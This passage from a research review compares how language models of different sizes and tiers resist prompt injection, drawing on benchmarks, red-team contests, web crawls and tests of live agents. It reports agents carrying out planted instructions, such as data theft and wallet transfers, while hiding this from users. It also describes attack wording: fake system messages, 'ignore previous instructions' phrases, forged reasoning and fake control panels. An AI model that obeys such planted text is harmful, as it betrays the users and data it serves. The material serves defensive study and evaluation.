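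A more competent model can make an attack more likely to succeed and harder to notice. The judge marked 26.3% of GPT-5's attacked runs as compromised, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, and the code found nearly as many successful attacks in GPT-5's runs as the judge did. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites for the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result would usually have seen nothing wrong.

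The two scores do not cleanly separate attempts from completed attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge with human labels and found that it tended to miss compromises. For GPT-5.4, the code counted more attacks than the judge (19.6% against 12.6%), which could not happen if the code counted only a subset of the judge's cases. The two Llama models also come from different releases.

How much a model reads may also affect how often it is compromised. Models that took more steps on unattacked tasks tended to have higher compromise rates (a correlation of about 0.50), while scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had a weak negative correlation with those rates (−0.28). More steps give a model more chances to encounter planted text. But longer runs by the same model were no more likely to be compromised, so the correlation with steps may reflect some other difference between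 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest compromise rate, 3.2%, because a spending limit cut its runs short and so limited its exposure. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that figure as robustness.

### Attacks that require little skill

If competence explains much of the rise with size, the rise should be smaller when the attacker's goal is easy enough for any model to achieve. Four experiments test roughly this prediction, and only some of their results support it.

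*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen-2.5 on a set of 480 synthetic prompts, which combined 40 attack texts with six ways of framing the task.

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% |
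| Qwen-2.5-14B, compressed | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The 3B and 7B models were equally accurate on clean prompts, so accuracy does not explain the ten-point gap between them. The 4.5-point drop from 7B to 14B is weaker evidence, because a gap of that size could be chance on a set this small. Yu and colleagues also stored the 14B model's weights at 4-bit precision to fit it on one graphics card, and compression may itself change how a model responds to attacks. The strongest evidence against size as an explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B's rate is 20 points below that of a Qwen model of nearly the same size and equal accuracy.

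The content of an attack can matter more than any of these differences. In a related test on the 7B model, orders such as "reply with INJECTED" worked 83% of the time, while attacks involving Pig Latin never worked.

Brooker's aviation study also compared models by size. The models only had to assess an airport's safety, so a misled model did not need to carry out any steps with tools. Seven open models from 8B to 120B were each attacked in 138 to 150 cases and gave compromised answers in 52.9% to 63.9% of them, with no trend by size. In the two families tested at more than one size, the rate barely changed. It was 63.9% for Llama at 8B and 63.2% at 70B, and 57.1% for gpt-oss at 20B and 56.7% at 120B.

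This comparison has no matched control (the same prompts run without the attack), so its rates include some answers that would have counted as compromised anyway. In Brooker's main tests, which did have controls, the automated judges marked 12.7% of gpt-oss-20b's clean answers and 4.3% of Qwen3-32B's as compromised. The planted texts in this comparison also came from an automated search for wording that misled Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model tested. That may have raised that model's compromise rate and hidden an advantage for small models.

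*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) uses a task that requires almost no skill. A simulated robot reads a label, and a language model chooses whether the robot drives to zone A or zone B. All five models obeyed a clean label that sent the robot to zone A. Dorzhiev then added a command to go to zone B in three ways: as an open order to ignore previous instructions, as a fake system message on a new line, and inside the markers that some chat models use around instructions.

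| Model | Open order | Fake system message | Instruction markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B (about 4B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B, about 13B active) | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The smallest model and the 70B model failed every time, while two models of intermediate size resisted the open order. Dorzhiev ran each text 100 times per model, but at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so the table represents about 15 tests rather than 1,500. The robot's legitimate commands also come from labels, so the models had no separate user instruction to compare with the planted one. Dorzhiev points out that the models differ in family, safety training and hosting provider as well as size, and claims only that size alone does not make a model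 robust.

In the experiment closest to the supplier example, reported in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that decide which documents best answer a query. They first recorded which document a model chose, then planted text in one it had not chosen and counted how often it switched to that document. Some of the planted texts were direct orders to choose the document, and others redefined what made a document relevant. The figures below are for choices between two documents, with the planted text at the end and 4,096 comparisons per setting.

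| Model | Direct order | Redefined relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are usually more vulnerable. In Qwen3, the effect of size depends on the attack. A direct order worked on almost every attempt at every size, and the 0.6B model was the easiest to mislead. Redefining relevance rarely worked at 1.7B and 8B but nearly always worked at 14B and 32B. This may be because the model has to understand and apply a new criterion, but the attack's 75.3% success rate on the 0.6B model does not fit that explanation. In Gemma-3, even the direct order worked more often on larger models.

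Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to a complete search system. A keyword search supplied 100 documents, the attacker planted text in all the irrelevant ones, and a model ranked the full set. The score covers the first ten results and runs from 0 to 1. Gemma-3-1B's score did not drop under attack, but only because the model could barely rank documents. It scored 0.23 without an attack, while the keyword search alone scored 0.51.

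Better rankers start with higher scores and can lose more points, so it is fairer to compare the share of the clean score that each model lost. Averaged over the four attack settings, Qwen3 lost 55% at 0.6B and 66% at 32B, while Gemma-3 lost 40% at 4B and 76% at 27B. Adjusting for competence has much the same effect here as it did on Xu and colleagues' results. The difference between sizes becomes modest in Qwen3 and stays large in Gemma-3.

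Flan-T5-XL, a 3B-parameter model in the study, was both useful and hard to mislead. It had the same clean score as Llama-3.1-8B, 0.695. Under attack, its score did not fall on average, while Llama's fell by 0.41. Flan-T5-XL has an older design, in which one part of the model reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design helps it resist attacks, but the models' training also differs. Flan-T5-XL would still make a poor orchestrator because it could not produce a ranked list in the required format.

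### The effect of wording, training and software

Most of these experiments use attacks that researchers wrote in advance and did not adjust for each model. In Dorzhiev's results, the 7B and 8B models would have looked completely safe if tested only with the open order, and completely unsafe if tested only with the fake system message. A real attacker can try several versions and keep the one that works. None of these comparisons includes a search for the best attack on each size of model, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the wording did not suit that model.

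Weak attacks can also hide a difference between models. When Brooker planted crude payloads in real notices, Claude Opus 5.5 relayed planted text in none of 40 outputs and the lighter Claude Haiku 5.5 in one. When the payloads were written like genuine notices, Opus relayed planted text in 5 of 80 outputs and Haiku in 13 of 80.

The effects of training are just as hard to separate from those of size. Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release of Qwen3-4B with the same number of parameters. Successful attacks rose from 115 to 156 and utility under attack rose from 25.6% to 50.3%, so the ratio of attack success rate to utility fell from 0.48 to 0.33. Changes in training therefore altered both the model's competence and its apparent willingness to carry out attacks, while its size stayed the same.

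Models in one family usually come from one developer and share much of their training. The rise in Gemma-4 may reflect the way Google trained those three models, and another developer's models of the same sizes might show no rise. To isolate size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, then repeat this with different training methods. None of these studies does so. *Skill-Inject* (2026), which planted instructions in the skill files that agents load to learn new tasks, also found that neither size nor general capability was consistently related to robustness.

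Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple terminal agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second attempt even in the terminal agent, because the researchers had selected attacks that succeeded the first time. Still, the models that were most vulnerable in the terminal agent were not always those on which the most attacks worked again, so a ranking of models from one agent may not hold in another.

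The closest available measurement for Orchestrator-8B is Xu and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B, its starting model. With no defense and its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B carried out 181 of 929 attacks and completed 36.1% of user tasks under attack. NVIDIA's further training could have made attacks more likely to succeed, as happened with the later release of Qwen3-4B, but nobody has published the test on Orchestrator-8B.

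## Red-team contests and provider tests of model families

Most of the comparisons above used fixed attacks. In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to break a model, with permission, and revise their attacks as they learn. An attack is *adaptive* when the attacker designs or revises it with knowledge of the defense.

Most of the models in these tests are commercial, and their providers do not publish parameter counts. Providers sell models in tiers, from a cheap, fast one to an expensive flagship, but price is only a rough guide to size. A developer who wants an inexpensive orchestrator would choose from the cheaper tiers.

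### The Gray Swan contest

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The contest had 41 scenarios, but the published success rates leave out four from an opening round.

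In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant wrote one piece of text for the agent to read, such as an e-mail, a code comment or part of a web page. For example, a user asks the agent to check for urgent e-mails, and the participant controls a marketing e-mail. The participant's goal is to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked that the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it.

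The attack success rate here counts every attempt, including those participants chose not to submit for judging. It ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants eventually succeeded in attacking Gemini in all 37 counted scenarios and Opus, the most robust model, in 13, or about a third.

Among the three Claude models, attacks succeeded most often against Haiku 4.5, as one might expect, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places it in the company's "small, fast model class". The success rate was 1.3% against Haiku, 1.0% against the mid-priced Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. The comparison is slightly uneven because Haiku reasoned before acting and the other two ran with reasoning off. Dziemian and colleagues tested only one model, Kimi K2, both ways. When they reran attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2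 with reasoning on and 35% with it off. If reasoning also helped Haiku resist attacks, the contest understated how much more vulnerable it is than the other two.

Much of the gap between Haiku's and Opus's attack success rates comes from their final replies to the user. When a Claude model took the harmful action, the attack also passed the check on the final reply 41.9% of the time for Haiku, 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing each model's success rate by that share suggests that Haiku took the harmful action in about 3.1% of attempts, Sonnet in 2.7% and Opus in 2.1%. These estimates are rough because nine scenarios used only one of the two checks. By these estimates, Haiku was about 1.5 times as likely as Opus to act on planted text, whereas the published success rates differ by a factor of 2.6. If the supplier assistant had already sent the contract to a stranger, an honest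 summary would help the manager respond but would not undo the disclosure.

Across all the models, capability was only weakly related to robustness. The correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31, and with so few models it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and harder to attack than the older Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

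Participants chose their own targets, so effort was uneven, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. This probably did not decide the ranking, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attack success rates were not clearly higher for models with more attackers. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the contest and commented on its design, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

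Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. A later experiment casts doubt on that bound. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the contest. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The contest rates therefore reflect what a few hundred people could find in three weeks, and a well-funded attacker with a trained program might find much more.

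### Attacks found on strong models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model in this test.

The set included 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5. Between 44% and 81% of them also worked on each of the other models. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

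An attacker therefore does not need to know which model runs a system with a weak orchestrator. Text that misleads a strong public model has a good chance of misleading a cheaper one too. Two models reading the same page are also not independent safeguards, because planted text that misleads a strong advisor may well have misled the small model that asked for advice.

The range of 44% to 81% is based on only 44 attacks, each run once per model. The attacks come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone beat Opus. Those scenarios may be easier to attack whatever the model, which would raise the transfer rates. The contest also had no model close to Orchestrator-8B in size. The two open models with a parameter count in their names have 70 billion and 235 billion parameters.

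One person can also succeed against many targets with a single reusable text. In 63 nearly identical attacks, one participant told the agent it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Fifteen attempts on each tier

Gray Swan later built a benchmark from a new set of 28 scenarios. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. All the models reasoned before acting.

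| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. It also refers to "the smaller Terra and Luna models", but nothing suggests that either is close to 8 billion parameters.

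In both families, the cheaper models were easier to attack. Luna's attack success rate was more than twice Sol's, and Sonnet 5's was three times Opus 5's. General ability does not seem to fully explain these gaps. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5's at half the price, yet attackers succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

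The difference between providers is larger still. Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, was much harder to attack than OpenAI's flagship. This result needs some caution because Anthropic ran the comparison and its own models came first, although Gray Swan built the benchmark with government institutes and other developers. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have made the competing models seem harder to attack, so they cannot explain Anthropic's lead.

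### Repeated attempts

An attacker can place the same text on many pages, or wait for an agent to read one page many times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, so the formula predicts a 38% chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The next table compares predicted and measured rates for other results. Those for Opus 4.5 come from an older Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last row comes from Anthropic's test of agents that operate a graphical screen.

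| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula's predictions are too high every time, and the error is largest when there are many attempts. The last row shows why, as all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one scenario. An attacker had a 7.5% chance per attempt in that scenario, while the 200 attempts at each of the other 13 all failed.

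The same pattern could explain the result for Sol. If attacks worked 14.5% of the time in 6 of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22, the average success rate would be 3.1% per attempt, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 19% of scenarios. The true distribution is probably less extreme, but any variation between scenarios makes the measured figure lower than the prediction.

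The supplier assistant does one kind of task repeatedly, so its risk depends on the success rate for that task, not on the average over 28 tasks. If its task is one of the vulnerable ones, an attacker will probably succeed within a few dozen attempts. An attacker who writes new text after each failure may also do better than one who uses a fixed set of texts. In the contest, successes accumulated at a nearly steady rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

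### Tests that rank the tiers differently

Anthropic also tested its models against adaptive attackers. An automated attacker called Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 graphical computer-use scenarios. For web browsing, the test used attacks by professional red-teamers and allowed 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without added safeguards, first with reasoning on and then with it off.

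| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / not reported | 0.82% / not reported | 29.7% / not reported |

Sonnet 5 was harder to attack than Opus 5 in coding and browsing, and easier in computer use. The browsing gap was small with reasoning on, when attackers beat Opus in 11 scenarios and Sonnet in 9. Attackers beat Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's most capable models, in 71 of the 129 browsing scenarios, so it was far easier to mislead there than the mid-priced Sonnet.

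Opus 4.8 did much worse than its successor on all three tests, which shows how much can change between releases in the same tier. Part of the gap in coding results may come from the test method, since Shade learned its coding attacks on earlier models and then used them on the latest ones.

Reasoning had no consistent effect either. It cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. These results therefore give no reason to assume that Orchestrator-8B's reasoning protects it.

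OpenAI's own tests rank Sol, Terra and Luna differently from the Gray Swan benchmark. Terra scored highest for robustness against known attacks delivered through search and function calls, at 0.946 out of 1, followed by Sol at 0.910 and Luna at 0.897. OpenAI later tested all three with GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded least often against Luna, the cheapest model, at 2.94% of attempts, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol.

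The source of the attacks may explain the conflict. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's attacks to improve GPT-5.6's defenses, whereas the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark came from contest participants. All three tiers may have learned to resist GPT-Red's methods about equally well, while the flagship may be better at extending that resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a provider's tests against its own attacker will make a cheap model's defenses look closer to the flagship's than they are.

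Training against an attacker can make a model more resistant to a known trick. In one such trick, the attacker plants text that imitates the model's reasoning, so that the model takes the attacker's conclusion for its own. This strategy had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the contest. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's version worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol.

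### Cheap models in late 2026

Developers might now choose Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, as a cheap orchestrator. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting adaptive attackers during coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was easier to attack than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. The article gives no success rates for these tests, so the size of the gap is unclear.

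Opus 5.5 is a demanding standard to compare other models against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Haiku 5.5 resists injections nearly as well as the larger models but is far behind them in other abilities. In a test of multi-stage hacking, a pre-release version completed 3.3% of the challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. A much less capable model can therefore be nearly as hard to mislead as the larger models in its family, at least when its provider has trained it for that. The supplier assistant reads text and calls tools directly, so it would avoid the graphical tasks in which Haiku 5.5 was most vulnerable to injections. But working only with text does not make it safe, since Haiku 5.5 relayed planted content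 more often than Opus 5.5 in Brooker's aviation tests.

A cheaper tier has also done well in open competition. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists GPT-6.1 Terra as the hardest to break of 24 models in a contest held November 16 to 27, 2026. Terra was the middle tier in the GPT-5.6 family. Attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts, compared with 11.4% for the easiest target, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests collect both prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model. The published summary does not separate the two, so Terra's result may owe more to refusing harmful requests than to resisting prompt injections.

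None of these tests covers an agent that directs others, and Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its alignment assessment of Opus 5. The company used another model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the assessment with internal records. The review, which Anthropic published in the system card, notes that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves as an orchestrator. It adds that preliminary internal measurements suggested Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to include such settings in future assessments.

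## Injected instructions found on the live web and in deployed agents

The attacks described so far came from researchers, contest participants or automated attackers. People also plant instructions on public web pages, where any agent that searches the web may read them. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, four researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for such instructions, then tested 13 models on a sample of what they found.

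### What people plant

The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". They searched for these in about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered each page and its HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index computers connected to the internet. Some matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers removed these, often judging similar matches as a group, and confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 matches as instructions meant for AI systems.

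In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages contained at least one confirmed injection, or about 8 in every million. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, even among popular domains, so an assistant that compares suppliers may encounter injections more often than average.

The researchers inferred the purpose of each injection. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

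| Apparent goal | Injections | Pages | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 3,358 | Do not train on this page |
| Detect AI agents | 3,096 | 2,356 | Include a certain phrase in the job application |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
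| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | E-mail any available passwords or keys |

Most of these injections look like attempts by website operators to keep automated readers away. In the Common Crawl data, website operators placed 80.6% of the injections, while comments and other user posts accounted for 1.8%.

Theft like that in the supplier example was very rare. A supplier would be more likely to plant text that promotes its own products, as 1,040 of the injections did. An assistant that followed that text would send Maria a biased comparison without making any unusual tool call, so a check on recipients or attachments would not detect the problem.

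About 99% of the injections explicitly told the model to drop its current task, partly because the search method looked for phrases of that kind. It could easily miss an instruction disguised as an error report or a routine step. A site can also show an injection to AI agents but not to ordinary crawlers. The counts are therefore a minimum, and they are little help in estimating how common subtle attacks are.

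### How 13 models responded

The researchers drew 100 different injections at random and asked each model to summarize the pages that contained them. They gave every page to every model in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all, and read each response to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Size class | Models | Runs | Followed the injection | No usable output | Pointed out the injection |
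|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8B) | Qwen3.5-0.8B, LFM-2 2.6B, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (8B to 70B) | Five models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 24B | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (70B and over) | Llama-3.1-70B, gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed (size unpublished) | GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 Mini | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 3.9% | 25.1% |

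Small models followed injections most often, but large models followed them at twice the rate of medium ones. The difference between large and medium models is based on 14 and 12 cases and could be due to chance.

The gap between small models and the rest is much clearer, but it is hard to apply to orchestrators. Two of the three small models have under 3 billion parameters, far fewer than Orchestrator-8B, while the medium class includes a 9B model. An orchestrator with 8 or 9 billion parameters is therefore on the border between the small class, which followed 4.2% of injections, and the medium class, which followed 0.6%.

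In several of the controlled comparisons, by contrast, smaller models were harder to attack than larger ones from the same family. The type of task may explain the difference. Following most of these injections only required writing different text, which even a very small model can do, so lack of skill offered less protection here. The summarizing models had no tools to misuse, and the results do not show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

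Small models also rarely warned the reader about injected instructions. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

### The effect of page format

Of the four formats, the plain text contained only the page's words, which a program extracted from the HTML. The HTML version kept the code, and the raw response also included the headers. The snapshot was a structured description of the page as a browser displays it.

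| Page format | Followed the injection | No usable output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute the high rate for plain text to the loss of the HTML code, which can reveal that a sentence is hidden from visitors to the website. About 87% of the injections were hidden, either in headers, comments or metadata, or in text too small or too faint to read.

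Some of the rates are low because the model failed before it produced a usable answer, not because it resisted the injection. HTML and raw responses are long, and many exceeded the amount of text a model could take in. Plain text and snapshots rarely caused failures, so they give the fairest comparison. Models followed injections more than three times as often in plain text as in snapshots.

The small models followed an injection in 24 of 300 plain-text runs, or 8.0%. That leaves 26 cases in the 900 runs with other formats, or 2.9%. Excluding the small models' 195 failed runs would raise this second rate to at most 3.7%, even if all of them were in those formats. The extra structure helped larger and closed models far more. The published rates imply that they followed an injection in about 27 of 1,000 plain-text runs and about 4 of 3,000 others.

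Developers have good reasons to simplify web pages for a small orchestrator, which may have a short context and is there to save money. Simplifying a page can make injected text easier for the model to follow, but it also removes some injections. About 70% of the injections were in places such as headers, comments and metadata, which conversion to plain text normally removes. The greater danger is text that a browser would hide but a converter keeps. The researchers suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign, and a program could check for it before discarding the HTML. This check would not catch an instruction that a supplier had written openly into a product description.

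### Strong models in a live agent

A larger model is not enough to make an agent safe. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their chats, mail and files. They installed it on a real server with working test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacks tried to make the agent send out private data, disable the firewall, run an unknown program or transfer money.

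Each of five strong models faced 169 attacks. An attack counted as successful if the planted text influenced the run and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. GPT-5.3 judged the records, and the researchers also checked for real effects such as sent mail and wallet transactions.

| Where the attack enters (attacks per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
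|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| E-mail (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

A fault in OpenClaw, not visible in the totals, let any member of a group chat give the agent orders, even someone without permission to message it privately. Zhao and colleagues found that the software passed group messages to the model under the user role, while it labeled tool results as tool results. The messages were also worded as direct requests, so the user label may not be the only reason the agent followed them.

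Outside the group chats, attacks succeeded against Opus in 3 of 154 cases and against Gemini in 35. The choice of model therefore made a large difference where the software labeled the text correctly, but no difference where it did not. This suggests that Orchestrator-8B is at risk, because it receives all tool output under the user role.

The public web post, which the agent fetched as reference material, is the closest match to the supplier assistant's situation. Four of the five models resisted all 50 attacks of this kind. The local file may have misled the models more often because it was a to-do list, where instructions are normal. Zhao and colleagues tested no small models, and all five strong ones now have newer competitors, so the results are more useful for finding an agent's weak points than for judging the effect of model size.

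Zhao and colleagues also repeated the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex with a filter on incoming text and rules that could block a tool call or send it to a person for approval. No attack succeeded, provided the person refused every harmful request. On ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls. The researchers wrote seven of the rules for resources in their own test, such as the wallet, and they do not claim the defense would work as well elsewhere.

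### OpenClaw's advice on small models

In the *Prompt injection* guide, OpenClaw's developers advise users to choose the best model of the latest generation for any agent that can run tools or reach files and networks. They advise against using smaller, older or weaker models to run agents with tools or to read untrusted mail. A boxed note in another copy of the guide calls the risk "often too high".

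The main reason given is that smaller and cheaper models are easier to hijack and more likely to misuse tools. The guide's only measurement of the effect of model size comes from the Gray Swan contest, which included no model near Orchestrator-8B's size.

Small models can also be at greater risk because of how people run them. Users often run them on their own hardware, where no provider filters the input, according to OpenClaw's *Local models* guide. The guide also warns that small or heavily compressed models can cut off part of their context and lose some of their safety behavior. Some self-hosted servers can treat certain character sequences in a web page as the markers that separate speakers' turns. A page could use them to forge a message from the user or the system, so OpenClaw removes the common markers from outside text. Developers can add some of these missing safeguards without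 changing the model.

For users who must run a small model, OpenClaw recommends read-only tools, little access to files, strict lists of permitted actions, and a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). It also recommends turning off web search and browsing unless the user tightly controls the input. It considers small models usually fine for chat when the input is trusted and they have no tools. The supplier assistant could not work within these limits because it has to search the web and send mail.

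OpenClaw's security audit warns users who give a small model web or browser tools without a sandbox. This check counts any model of up to 300 billion parameters as small, including gpt-oss-120B, one of the "large" models in the web study. According to OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, the warning can be critical or informational, and the audit does not fix the problem automatically.

A small model can also end up directing an agent without much planning. One sample OpenClaw configuration runs the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a local model as the first fallback, and doesn't restrict the local model's tools any further. OpenClaw's developers recommend the largest local model a user can host, but if a user chose a small one, a weak orchestrator could have the same tool access as Sonnet whenever the hosted service failed.

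### Reported attacks and incidents

Deliberate attacks appear to have become more common since the October 2025 crawl. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* says that Google reported a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

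Established companies have planted instructions too. The Hacker News reported in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents With Requests for Sensitive Local Data* (2026) that Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts requesting local data.

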